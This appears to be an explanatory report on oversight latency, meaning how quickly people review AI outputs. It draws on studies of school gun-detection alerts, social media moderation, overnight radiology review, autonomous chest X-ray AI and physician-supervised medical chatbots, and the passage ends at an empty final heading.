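# Oversight latency: how soon people review AI decisions in medicine, content moderation, coding and trading

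## What oversight latency is and how to measure it

Oversight latency is the time between an automated system's output or action and when a human decision about it takes effect. It matters wherever software works too fast, or in too great a volume, for people to follow. Hospitals use AI to read scans, platforms use it to filter posts, programmers let it write and run code, and brokers' programs place orders in fractions of a second. Someone has to choose whether a person approves each action first, watches it live, checks it within hours or audits it months later. Early review can stop an error before it hurts anyone, but it leaves the reviewer little time and may delay correct outputs along with wrong ones. Late review allows more thought, but some of the damage has happened by then.

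A false alarm at an American school shows how oversight latency works and how easy it is to measure wrongly. On 20 October 2025 Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was eating Doritos while he waited with friends for a ride home. Omnilert's software, which searches school camera footage for objects that look like firearms, raised an alert about him. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 pm, and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police representative had looked at the images and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal nevertheless reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first officer arrived at 7:23. Four students sued in November 2026. They allege that officers came with guns drawn, ordered them to their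 knees, handcuffed them and searched them, as Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?*.

The principal had missed the cancellation. Maryland's inspector general for education found, according to The Baltimore Banner, that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image, which on a phone could cause a user to overlook the message calling off the alert. The principal noticed that message only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

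Three people reached the right decision within two minutes, but it took effect only after the police had arrived, which was too late to help the students. The latency was therefore at least 19 minutes from the alert.

### The four parts of latency

The total divides into four stretches of time:

latency = time to detect + time in the queue + time to decide + time to carry out the decision

Detection runs from the output until a person or an automatic filter marks it as needing a human decision. This takes no time if every output goes to a reviewer, but it can take months if the only signal is a complaint. The queue lasts from then until a reviewer opens the case, and deciding is the review itself. Carrying out covers everything between the decision and its effect, such as deleting the post, phoning the patient, reversing the trade, or getting a cancellation to all 15 people who had received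 the Kenwood alert.

Timing each stretch separately shows which one needs fixing. At Kenwood, the first three stretches took about two minutes in total, and the failure came in the fourth. Hiring more reviewers would not have helped, but a link that showed "cancelled" across the enlarged picture might have.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. These steps closely match detection, decision and execution, but none covers the time spent in the queue, which may be the longest part for a busy team. They also point out that the time between a warning sign and the failure limits what anyone can do. For example, a latency of ten minutes leaves time to act on a failure that is an hour away, but not on one that is a minute away.

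Two mistakes are common when measuring oversight latency. The first is timing only part of the process. Starting the clock when a user complains omits the time before anyone noticed the error, and stopping it when the reviewer clicks omits the time needed to carry out the decision. The second is averaging only over corrected errors, which excludes every error that nobody found. A latency figure therefore needs to be reported with a catch rate, the share of harmful or wrong outputs that reviewers stop or correct.

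### Why the clock does not classify a design

The point of effect is the moment an output starts to change the world, such as when a message goes out, a command runs or an order trades. What a reviewer can still achieve depends on when they review the output relative to this point, and four terms describe that timing.

- **Review before effect**: the output waits until a person approves it, whether that takes a second or a day.
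- **Real-time review**: a person decides as the system acts, either by approving an action immediately before it runs or by watching with the power to stop it.
- **Near-real-time review**: a person looks minutes to hours after the point of effect, while they can still prevent much of the harm.
- **Retrospective review**: a person looks after most of the harm has occurred, in order to repair damage and correct the system.

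Real-time review and review before effect overlap in one case, when a programmer approves a command seconds before it runs.

Elapsed time alone is a poor way to sort these cases, because it doesn't show whether a person reviewed the decision before it took effect. Suppose software drafts a letter refusing someone a benefit, and an official reads it a day later and throws it away. The latency is 24 hours, but the refusal never reached anyone. If a risk officer checks a share order one second after it has traded, the latency is only one second, but the firm already owns the shares.

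*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies human involvement by its causal role in a decision, and so defines two terms that people have long used loosely, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its decision without that person's contribution, a role the paper calls a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces its decision by default and the person can prevent, change or override it, a role the paper calls a switch. Baum and Laux therefore see a difference in kind between "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time", even if both designs give the human the same thirty seconds. An older scale of automation levels, from which these two descriptions come, treats the move from the first to the second as one more small step.

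When the reviewer is away, outputs behind a gate pile up and people have to wait for them, while outputs from a system with a switch go out unreviewed.

Baum and Laux divide the on-the-loop role into three modes. In *synchronous* involvement, a person monitors the system live and can intervene at once. If the system holds its outputs for periodic batch review, they call this "synchronous with latency", because a person can still step in before the outputs take effect. (If no output can leave the batch without a signature, that signature is a gate under their definitions.) In *asynchronous* involvement, a person goes through logs or audits later, and corrections affect the system's future behaviour. The tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) work roughly this way when they read records of students' chats with an AI and give feedback on its answers. In *anticipatory*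 involvement, people set limits before the system acts and revise them after inspecting what it did. For example, a car's emergency braking is too fast for anyone to supervise, but a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

Baum and Laux's asynchronous class is too coarse for measuring harm. It includes both a moderator who deletes a post two hours after publication and an auditor who finds the same post six months later. The moderator can still keep the post from everyone who would have seen it later that evening, while the auditor can only help improve the filter. The split between near-real-time and retrospective review separates these cases.

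Much of the same structure appears in work on agents, AI systems that take actions with software tools, such as running commands or editing files. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists three common patterns: approval before every consequential action, review of results afterwards, and autonomous running that halts for a person when it meets a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation. Under the third pattern, an error that triggers no signal does not halt the agent. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) puts human control before and after the agent's run, on the grounds that constant monitoring would defeat the autonomy people wanted from the agent. This design has no latency for errors covered by limits set before the run, because the human decision came first, but for an error that nobody foresaw, latency runs until the next inspection.

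Other writers define oversight differently. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" for operational measures before or during a system's operation and "oversight" for governance and for review afterwards. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), concentrates on real-time oversight, when an operator can still intervene before the output takes effect. Baum and Laux restrict "human oversight" to people on the loop who have the preparation and the means to intervene, so a clerk who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop but does not provide oversight. Oversight latency can be measured in all of these arrangements, but it only measures how long a decision took, not whether the decision was good.

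### How much harm a review can still prevent

An error's harm curve gives the share of its total harm that has occurred by a given time after the point of effect. A wrong payment may do all its harm at once, while a false rumour does it over hours. With the curve in hand, one can write down what a review is worth:

harm prevented = catch rate × share of harm that has not yet occurred + harm repaired afterwards − costs of waiting and reviewing

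Delaying review tends to move the first two terms in opposite directions. A reviewer with more time and evidence may catch more errors, though experiments are needed to measure how many more, but the share of harm that can still be prevented shrinks. Repair counts only for errors that someone finds, and some harms can't be repaired.

An example with invented figures shows the trade. Let harm have a half-life of 6 hours, so that half of it has occurred after 6 hours, three quarters after 12, and the share still preventable after *d* hours is 2^(−*d*/6). An instant check catches 14% of errors and so prevents 14% of the harm. A careful check catches 60%. Leaving repair and costs aside, its value depends on when it comes:

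| Delay after the point of effect | Harm still to come | Prevented by the careful check |
|---|---|---|
| None (output held until reviewed) | 100% | 60% |
| 2 hours | 79% | 48% |
| 6 hours | 50% | 30% |
| 12.6 hours | 23% | 14% |
| 24 hours | 6% | 4% |

After about 12.6 hours, the careful check does no better than the instant one. In general, a slower check does better until its delay, in half-lives, reaches the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of its catch rate to the faster check's. Here the ratio is 60/14, which gives 2.1 half-lives.

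The top row of the table makes holding every output look best, but the harm from delay can change that. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the system produces 200 correct outputs for each harmful one, and that delaying a correct output by an hour does 0.1% as much harm as a bad output. Holding everything for two hours prevents 60% of the harm but adds 200 × 2 × 0.1% = 40% through delay, for a net gain of 20%. Releasing everything and checking two hours later gains 48%. If delay did a tenth as much harm, holding would gain 56% and be the better design. The choice therefore depends on how much people mind waiting for correct outputs, which has nothing to do with the reviewer's skill.

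Real harm curves are hard to find, and the best-measured ones concern social media, where researchers can count how a post's audience grows. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) presents a formal model of this kind and cites half-lives of 24 minutes for a post on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook and 8.8 days on YouTube. A review after two hours would therefore come too late to prevent most of the harm on Twitter, but early enough to prevent almost all of it on YouTube. With the invented catch rates above, the careful check would keep its advantage for about 50 minutes on Twitter and 18 days on YouTube.

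*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) directly measured how quickly Facebook posts gain engagement. The researchers used daily records of posts from 2,551 American news sources around the Capitol riot of January 2021, and inferred removal times from when posts disappeared. In normal times, 90% of all likes, shares and comments arrived within 30 hours of posting. The median removal came at 21 hours, and removals prevented about 21% of the engagement the researchers predicted the posts would otherwise have had. From 12 January, nearly a week after the riot, much older posts were also removed; 1,416 of these removals prevented less than 1% of predicted future engagement. Engagement is a stand-in for harm, and the researchers could not tell from the records whether Facebook or the publisher deleted a post, but that does not affect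 the measurement of how quickly engagement built up.

That shape differs from the steady halving in the worked example. If harm halved steadily every 105 minutes, almost none would be left to prevent after 21 hours. Some of the gap arises because individual removals came earlier than the median. The rest probably reflects a long tail, in which attention falls steeply at first and then slowly. Schneider and Rizoiu include such a tail in their model, and also account for the fact that deleting a post prevents replies to its replies. For tweets under the hashtag #climatescam, they estimate a typical half-life of only seven and a half minutes, yet find that removal at 24 hours still avoids 29% of the harm. For #americafirst, where each post set off fewer others, the figure is 13%. A half-life alone can therefore make late review look less useful than it is, so anyone choosing a review time also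 needs the later part of the curve.

### Why queues lengthen so sharply

Reviewers rarely choose the delay in such calculations, because cases wait for attention, and the wait grows far faster than the workload. Cases arrive irregularly, and reviewers can't save idle hours for the next rush, so the closer a team is to full workload, the less spare time it has to clear a backlog. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply the standard formula to people who check AI output. The mean wait is ρ/(1 − ρ), times a factor for how much review times vary, times the mean review time, where ρ is the share of the team's capacity that incoming work uses up. Suppose reviews last 24 minutes on average and vary enough to make the middle factor 1 (these figures are also invented). The average delay, including the review, is then 2 hours at 80% of capacity, 4 hours at 90%, 8 hours at 95% and more than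 13 hours at 97%, which is past the point where the careful check in the worked example lost its advantage. At 100% or above, the queue has no stable length. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies Little's law, by which expected delay equals the backlog divided by the rate at which reviewers clear it, so a backlog without limit means a delay without limit. Lykouris (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, accordingly argues that a platform's algorithm must account for delay, as well as wrong classifications and unreviewed posts, when it decides what to send to people. Load can also lower the catch rate. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, each minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so a sensible reviewer under pressure lets more drafts through unread. In one of their calculations, when risky drafts became more frequent, the chance of error at which a reviewer would check a draft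 rose from about 11% to 33%.

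## Hospital scans checked the next morning

Teaching hospitals have long let a junior doctor's reading of a scan take effect before a senior doctor checks it. At night a resident, a doctor training to be a radiologist, reads the scan and issues a provisional report. The emergency doctor acts on that report, because a patient with a bad headache can't wait until morning to find out whether they need surgery. Hours later a senior radiologist reads the same scan and issues the final report. If the two reports differ on something that matters, someone phones the ward or the patient. This is near-real-time review of every output, though people rather than AI do the first reading as well as the check. Several hospitals have recorded what happened to the patients.

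### Twenty-eight corrections in Toronto

Friedman, Merman and Chopra (2013) tracked such corrections in two Toronto emergency departments from April to October 2011 (*Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees*). They asked 40 emergency doctors to log any misreading that made them call a patient back, change treatment or worry about a significant impact. They did not tell the radiology department about the study, so that the radiologists would not change how they worked.

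The doctors logged 28 errors in 18,185 images, or 0.15%. In 23 of these, the resident had missed something. The median time from the provisional report to the correction was 4.8 hours, the mean was 8.6 hours and the longest was 48.4 hours. Nineteen of the 28 patients had left the department by the time the emergency doctor heard about the error, but the doctors reached every patient by phone.

Those delays don't include the time it took to phone patients at home and bring them back. In several cases, staff also failed to follow the hospital's rules on telling the emergency doctor promptly.

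The correction had a major clinical impact in 16 cases, where "major" means a change in care, not harm to the patient. All 16 patients needed an immediate referral to a specialist, the decision on hospital admission changed for nine, and surgical care changed for six. Doctors told a researcher that the error had probably caused extra pain in five cases, a longer hospital stay in seven and further illness in three. They reported no deaths and no altered long-term outcomes. Similarly, in 19 of the 28 cases, the chart review found that treatment changed but a 24-hour delay would not have made things worse.

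The count of 28 is a minimum, because busy doctors had to remember to write each case in a binder and nobody compared the binder with the radiology records. The doctors judging the impact had treated the patients themselves and already knew how the cases had gone, so hindsight may have biased their judgments. Only one physician rated the charts, and nobody followed the patients over the long term. The hospital also brought in senior radiologists out of hours from August 2011, partway through the study, which may have shortened some of the delays. The sample is also small. Even if one such error in ten did lasting harm, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of finding none in 28 cases.

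### More errors when seniors do the counting

*Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) covers all 993 CT and MRI scans that residents reported overnight and consultants then reviewed at a Nottingham hospital over three weeks in 2022. The consultants disagreed with 144 of the residents' reports (14.5%). In 56 cases (5.6% of all scans), the difference could have altered the patient's treatment. Of those, 18 (1.8% of all scans) were major, meaning they involved a critical finding that might affect the patient's long-term outcome.

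Most of the Toronto images were plain X-rays, which produced few logged errors. On CT scans alone, the Toronto doctors logged 23 errors in 4,888 scans, or 0.47%, so the Nottingham rate is about 12 times as high. The definitions differ, since Nottingham counted any discrepancy that could have changed treatment, even if no doctor had to act. But much of the gap probably arises because Toronto relied on doctors to volunteer their cases. Major errors occurred in 1.8% of scans, or nearly one a night at this one hospital.

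Dean and colleagues checked the patients' notes and later scans after two years and found no documented harm from any of the discrepancies. They credit the morning review with correcting the errors in time. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group without the review, and harm that nobody traced to the scan could be missing from the notes.

### Calling patients back

If a patient has already gone home when an error is found, the remedy is to recall them. *Patient recalls associated with resident-to-attending radiology report discrepancies* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2022) examined eight years of recalls at a large hospital in Seoul. Radiologists there report critical errors to a liaison doctor over a dedicated phone line, an automatic text alerts the on-call physicians, and a doctor then phones the patient.

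The hospital recalled 759 patients, and the researchers lost track of 73 of them. Of the other 686, 147 needed admission and 41 had an adverse outcome, in 40 cases a delayed operation. None died in hospital within 30 days. This is stronger evidence on deaths than Toronto's 28 cases, but it doesn't count deaths outside hospital or any among the 73 lost patients. Patients also have to agree to return. Only about 60% to 80% went back to the emergency department, depending on the type of disease, and some chose an outpatient clinic instead.

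In the Seoul data, 24% of recalled patients needed admission when the final report came more than nine hours after the provisional one, against 17% when it came sooner. After adjustment for the type of disease, the type of scan and whether the finding was critical, the odds of admission were 1.65 times as high with the longer delay. Son and colleagues suggest that illness progresses while the patient waits. Mild diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel wall, is treatable at home if doctors find it early, but it can lead to perforation.

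That may be right, but the hospital did not assign delays at random. Long waits mostly follow scans taken at night and on weekends, when no senior radiologist is in the building, and people who seek emergency care at 3 am may be sicker to begin with. Recalled patients scanned during those hours did have more admissions, and the researchers' final model did not adjust for the time of the scan. Late reports also had no link with adverse outcomes (odds ratio 1.00), which is surprising if delay made people sicker. But with only 41 such outcomes, the data are compatible with anything from half the odds to nearly double. A better test would compare scans taken at the same hours of the night, before and after a hospital hires senior radiologists to work nights.

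### When a few hours' wait is tolerable

Harm stays low in these hospitals because serious errors are a small share of all readings, staff can reach the patient, and most of the diseases move slowly compared with the review. The Toronto patients were easy to reach because all but one lived at home and only one needed a translator. A wrong phone number would extend a five-hour delay indefinitely. Friedman and colleagues advise doctors to check phone numbers before patients leave and to warn them that a call may come within 24 to 36 hours.

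Some diseases worsen much faster than others. In Seoul, patients with missed neurological findings went back to the emergency department most often but seldom needed admission, probably because many had small bleeds after a head injury that were unlikely to worsen quickly. Digestive diseases were more dangerous, with 39% of those patients needing admission and 11% having an adverse outcome.

In *Interpretation discrepancies of abdominal imaging by on-call radiology residents*, Yang, Lim and colleagues (2022) reviewed 1,132 patients at a hospital in Incheon, South Korea, nearly all with CT scans of the abdomen. Residents and seniors disagreed on 64, and 33 of those patients had surgery or another procedure late. Thirty patients had a potentially life-threatening finding that the resident had got wrong, including 14 with active bleeding, 10 with a blocked bowel and six with a ruptured organ.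 One resident reported a sluggish bowel in a patient who had a perforated colon cancer. More than half of the 30 were already in a hospital bed, so staff could easily reach them, but they needed a correct reading that night and the final reports took one to two days. Yang and colleagues did not measure how much the delays hurt these patients, but for a patient who is bleeding, most of the harm may happen before the final report is ready.

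A hospital could therefore keep next-morning review for most scans and send those with suspected bleeding or obstruction to a senior doctor at once. This works only if the resident suspects the problem, and in 23 of the 30 dangerous cases the resident had not seen the sign at all. That is a reason to choose urgent scans by the patient's symptoms as well as by the provisional report.

### AI that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist

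Some AI systems now report chest X-rays without the morning check that the resident's reports get. They report the X-rays that look clearly normal and leave the rest to a radiologist. Their appeal is that they could reduce the backlog. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report.

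Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, obtained the first European certification for such a product, ChestLink. Even with certification, autonomous reporting is not allowed in the UK, where a human must sign every report, as Nash and colleagues explain. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands tested ChestLink on about 20,000 X-rays, but Oxipit acknowledges in *Transforming radiology workflows* that a physician there must still validate the results.

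Most evidence on miss rates therefore comes from trials in which radiologists also read the X-rays. Vasilev, Sychev and colleagues ran three AI products on X-rays from routine health checks in Moscow (*Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations*, 2025). Storey, Chung and colleagues ran a commercial product for a year at five sites of the UK's National Health Service (NHS), in a "silent" trial where the output did not affect care (*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, 2026).

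| | Moscow health checks | Five NHS sites |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 575,549 | 63,083 |
| Share the AI called normal | 54.8% | 20% |
| Clinically significant misses | 290 | 31 |
| Misses per X-ray | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Misses per normal report | 0.09% | 0.25% |

Both teams give an overall miss rate of 0.05%, but that figure divides the misses by all the X-rays, including those that would go to a radiologist anyway. The last row shows the risk of a miss for patients whose X-rays the AI reported as normal. It was about 1 in 1,100 in Moscow and 1 in 400 at the NHS sites, where more of the patients were probably ill. The NHS figure is also likely to be a minimum, because experts re-examined only the films on which the AI and the radiologist's report disagreed, so they would not have counted a tumour that both had missed.

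Radiologists also miss abnormalities, perhaps more often than AI does. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies and found that the AI systems flagged 97.8% of abnormal films (their pooled sensitivity). In one study the AI missed 0.33% of abnormal films and radiologists missed 13.5%. Developers can get such figures by setting the software to flag anything doubtful, but it then clears fewer normal films. At the NHS sites it cleared only 35% of them. The reviewers conclude that the technology is ready for clinical use, yet they rate the certainty of the evidence as low. Only two of the 11 studies were prospective, and the larger was the Moscow trial, which several of the reviewers had run.

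In *Errors in automated triage of preventive chest scans*, the same Moscow group (Bazhin, Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy, 2025) examined what the software had missed. Of the 290 significant misses, 188 were infiltrates, cloudy areas that can mean pneumonia or tuberculosis, and 78 were small shadows of the kind that can be an early tumour. One patient, aged 28, had a fever, a productive cough and crackles in the right lung, but the software found nothing on an X-ray that showed a shadow 103 mm across. In 68% of the significant misses, the patient's history or earlier scans held information that could have prevented the error, but the software had only the image. Running a second AI product over the films cut the number of discrepancies by 31.6%, which is useful but well short of the complete elimination of significant errors that the group, in its 2026 review, expects from double reading.

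### Auditing reports that nobody else has read

Hospitals usually monitor radiology by comparing one reader's report with another's. Nash and colleagues point out that this is impossible when the AI's report is the only one. They propose that radiologists re-read a random sample of the films the AI reported as normal, and they expect incident reports to be too rare to rely on. Oxipit says that audit tools and periodic audits continue after ChestLink starts reporting alone. Published results on how many errors such audits catch in routine use are much harder to find than trial results.

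Re-reading a small random sample of reports cannot replace the morning review, because it would miss most of the errors. The NHS trial had 12,422 normal reports and 31 known significant misses. A radiologist who re-read 5% of those reports would look at about 620 films and could expect to find one or two of the misses, leaving about 29 patients with a wrong report. If the software missed twice as many, the same sample would turn up about three, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Sampling on this scale might still reveal a very large failure.

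Software can re-read every film cheaply. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) used AI to check more than 25,000 chest X-rays after radiologists had signed the reports. An external radiologist examined the disagreements. They found 35 relevant misses, 25 of them lung nodules. A second program could also check an AI's normal reports, though the 31.6% reduction in Moscow suggests that different programs miss many of the same abnormalities.

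### How far the trainee evidence carries over

The hospital studies show that a wrong reading usually does little lasting harm if a senior doctor corrects it within hours, but not that it is harmless if nobody looks again. When software issues a report on its own, nobody may check the scan until the patient returns with worse symptoms. A small tumour grows slowly enough that a correction the next day is in time, but a correction a year later may be too late. The software also repeats its mistakes at every hospital that installs it, whereas one resident's weak spot affects only that resident's shifts.

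Autonomous reporting should be judged by its own miss rate and by what patients would get otherwise, which may be a 30-day wait rather than a radiologist reading every film the next morning. By the queueing formula given earlier, removing a fifth of the films from a team working at 95% of capacity would cut the average wait to about a sixth. The real gain would be smaller, because normal films are quick to read and the rest are harder. People with abnormal X-rays could still get their diagnoses much sooner, and a fair trial would weigh that benefit against the misses.

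The trainee evidence applies more directly to AI that drafts a report for a radiologist to review. The US Food and Drug Administration gave two such tools "breakthrough" status, which speeds up their assessment but is not approval (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). If doctors acted on the drafts overnight and a radiologist read every scan the next morning, this would closely match the arrangement in Toronto and Nottingham. The drafts need that review because they can miss findings. In a large chest X-ray study summarised in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026), expert readers recorded missed findings in 18.5% of their assessments of AI reports, compared with 17.8% for radiologists' reports.

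## Medical chatbots: live supervision and review before advice is sent

A medical chatbot writes directly to patients, who can act on a wrong answer before a doctor has seen it. Google has tested two ways for doctors to supervise such a chatbot, both using versions of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a large language model system that asks people about their symptoms and works out possible diagnoses. In a Boston clinic, physicians watched the chats live and could stop them. In a simulation with actors, AMIE took the patient's history but withheld its advice until a doctor had reviewed it. Baum and Laux would call the Boston physician's role a switch and the reviewing doctor's role a gate.

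### One physician for every chat

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE on 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston primary care clinic. Up to five days before the visit, each patient typed answers to AMIE's questions and then received a list of possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched the whole chat through a shared screen on a video call, with camera and microphone off.

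The physician had to interrupt if any of four things happened:

- there was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- the chat caused the patient significant distress
- the physician saw a potential for clinical harm
- the patient asked to stop.

None of the seven supervising physicians stopped a chat, but they commented three times, either during the chat or at the end. In one case, a physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. In another, a physician explained when to seek emergency care. In the third, a physician corrected AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming.

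After each chat, the physician stayed on the call to answer questions and correct any errors. Many errors are too small to justify an interruption, and this debrief lets a physician fix them within minutes, before the patient has had much chance to act on them. Unlike the Toronto doctors, the physician did not have to phone patients, because the Boston patients were still at their computers.

This protection takes up a physician for the full length of every chat. The supervisor was never the doctor who later saw the patient, so each case occupied two clinicians, and any time AMIE saved at the appointment required another clinician's time during the chat. Supervisors also had to help some patients with logins and screen sharing, and chats with older patients often ran long because the patients typed slowly or had complicated histories. The screen-sharing requirement excluded anyone who had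 only a phone. Brodeur and colleagues call live supervision "resource intensive" but see it as a gold standard for safety.

A cheaper arrangement is to review replies soon after they are sent. At the telehealth company Alan, a physician must rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes. One doctor could presumably cover several such chats at once, but a patient might follow a bad reply before the doctor rates it.

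### What zero stops in 100 chats can show

A study can record no stops even if some chats need stopping. If the true rate is *p* and the chats are independent, the chance of seeing none in 100 is (1 − *p*)^100. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 2.95%, so the result is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%. At 2.95%, the clinic's 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period would have led to about 43 stops. To bring the upper limit down to 1 in 1,000, a study would need about 3,000 chats without a stop.

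Even the 3% limit applies only to patients like those in the study. The researchers excluded anyone who needed emergency care, was known to be pregnant or had a mental health complaint. They later excluded two more people whose pregnancy-related or mental health concerns emerged during the chat. Such people would regularly use a chatbot open to the public. The patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which probably discouraged them from challenging AMIE with claims they had found online.

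The number of stops is also a poor guide to the number of errors. If AMIE wrote something dangerous and the supervisor missed it, the chat would still count as safe. For 10 of the 98 patients who went on to their appointments, AMIE's list left out the final diagnosis, which a panel later determined from eight weeks of medical records. A supervisor watching the chat could hardly have known the diagnosis was missing. Live supervision is better at catching distress and obvious danger than a plausible diagnosis that later proves wrong.

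Patients depended on the clinic's doctors to catch that second kind of error at the appointment. The doctors were supposed to read the chat beforehand, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not had the chance.

### Holding the advice until a doctor has read it

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) moved the doctor's review to after the chat. Their version of AMIE asks about symptoms and medical history but may not offer a diagnosis or recommend treatment for the individual patient. A second program checks each reply for such advice and rewrites it if necessary. When the chat ends, AMIE prepares a structured medical note and a draft message with a diagnosis and next steps. A doctor reads both with the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

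The researchers tried this on 60 scenarios played by actors. For comparison, a group of early-career doctors and a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants took histories from the same actors under the same rule. Experienced doctors reviewed all the cases without knowing who or what had taken the history.

Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less doctor time than a full consultation by text. But the consultation times came from an earlier study, and doctors rarely consult by typing, so the time saved over an ordinary appointment could be different. The simulation also timed only the review. In a real clinic, a case would first wait in a queue, and the patient would get no advice until a doctor had reviewed it.

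The evidence that AI saves time is weaker in clinics that use it to draft replies to patients' messages. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, examined 23 studies of such drafts and found no strong evidence that they save time. Doctors felt less burdened, but reply times did not change significantly in early pilots, and in one pilot doctors spent longer reading. An analysis of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations, described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), suggests that doctors may need longer to edit a draft than to write the reply themselves. Replies to messages are short, though, so there is less time to save than in a consultation where software takes the whole history.

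Holding advice for review also works only if the software detects that it has written advice. Raters judged that AMIE kept to the rule in 90% of scenarios, against 72% for the early-career doctors. The lapses were mild, such as suggesting that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. Raters found no case in which AMIE had definitely given medical advice, but any advice the software fails to hold reaches the patient without review.

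### Two different figures of 93.3%

The reviewing doctors accepted AMIE's message to the patient, with or without edits, in 56 of 60 scenarios (93.3%). Independent physicians rated the diagnoses before and after the doctors' edits. By their ratings, the edits improved diagnostic quality in 4 scenarios, made it worse in 13 and left it unchanged in the other 43.

| Effect of the doctor's edits on diagnostic quality | Scenarios | Share |
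|---|---|---|
| Better | 4 | 6.7% |
| No change | 43 | 71.7% |
| Worse | 13 | 21.7% |

The two percentages match by coincidence. The acceptance figure measures how often the reviewing doctor was willing to send the message, while the edit figure depends on whether other physicians thought the edits had improved the diagnosis. The two figures differ for nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Reviewing doctors also accepted 93.3% of their messages, but the share of cases in which edits did not improve the diagnosis was only 83.3%.

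Neither figure measures the share of errors that doctors caught, since doctors might accept nearly everything because the drafts are good or because they read them carelessly. AMIE's diagnoses were good, with automated scoring finding the correct condition at the top of its list in 81.7% of scenarios, so doctors could more easily make them worse than better. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that some of the decline may be regression toward the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones.

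The doctors' review helped in ways that a diagnosis score doesn't measure. They corrected details that AMIE had made up or recalled incorrectly, and their edits improved its plans for follow-up. Such errors can affect the diagnosis, as when AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. But in 43.3% of scenarios, the independent physicians thought the reviewing doctors had not edited the message correctly, either missing a needed change or making an unneeded one.

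Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating these results as a forecast for real clinics. Actors played the patients, and all 60 scenarios had known answers. The doctors were new to the workflow and had no specific training in it. They could only send the message or request a follow-up, and in interviews they asked for ways to phone the patient, order tests or call an ambulance. They made some edits for billing or to meet other clinicians' needs, and the raters may not have valued those edits. The researchers expect trained doctors to do better, which seems likely, but a full inbox could make them read less, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model.

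### Planted errors in drafted replies

Biro and colleagues (2025) measured how often doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients, using a simulation in which the researchers knew where the errors were. *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, describes the simulation. Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 drafts, edited them as they saw fit and "sent" them. Four drafts contained serious errors: one misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

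In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors each reviewed four AI-drafted replies that contained errors. On average they missed two thirds of the errors, so about 53 of the 80 replies were sent with the error still in them. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent each erroneous draft unedited. Five noticed the child's ketoacidosis, and one doctor corrected all four errors. Ninety percent of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance.

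These doctors could have stopped the errors before they took effect, but they caught only about a third of them. One likely reason is approval fatigue, since most of the drafts they read were fine. However, the sample was small, and no real patient depended on the answers. The study also had no group of doctors writing unaided, so it can't show how many of the same mistakes doctors would have made themselves.

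How much this matters depends on how often real drafts are dangerous. Hu and colleagues cite a study of 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of the AI drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. If doctors caught a third of those, they would still send nearly five dangerous replies per 100. This estimate is only an illustration, because it combines two simulations, and clinicians in early pilots used no more than about 20% of drafts on average. Newer models may make such errors less often, but rarer errors could be harder for a tired reader to spot.

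### When waiting is the danger

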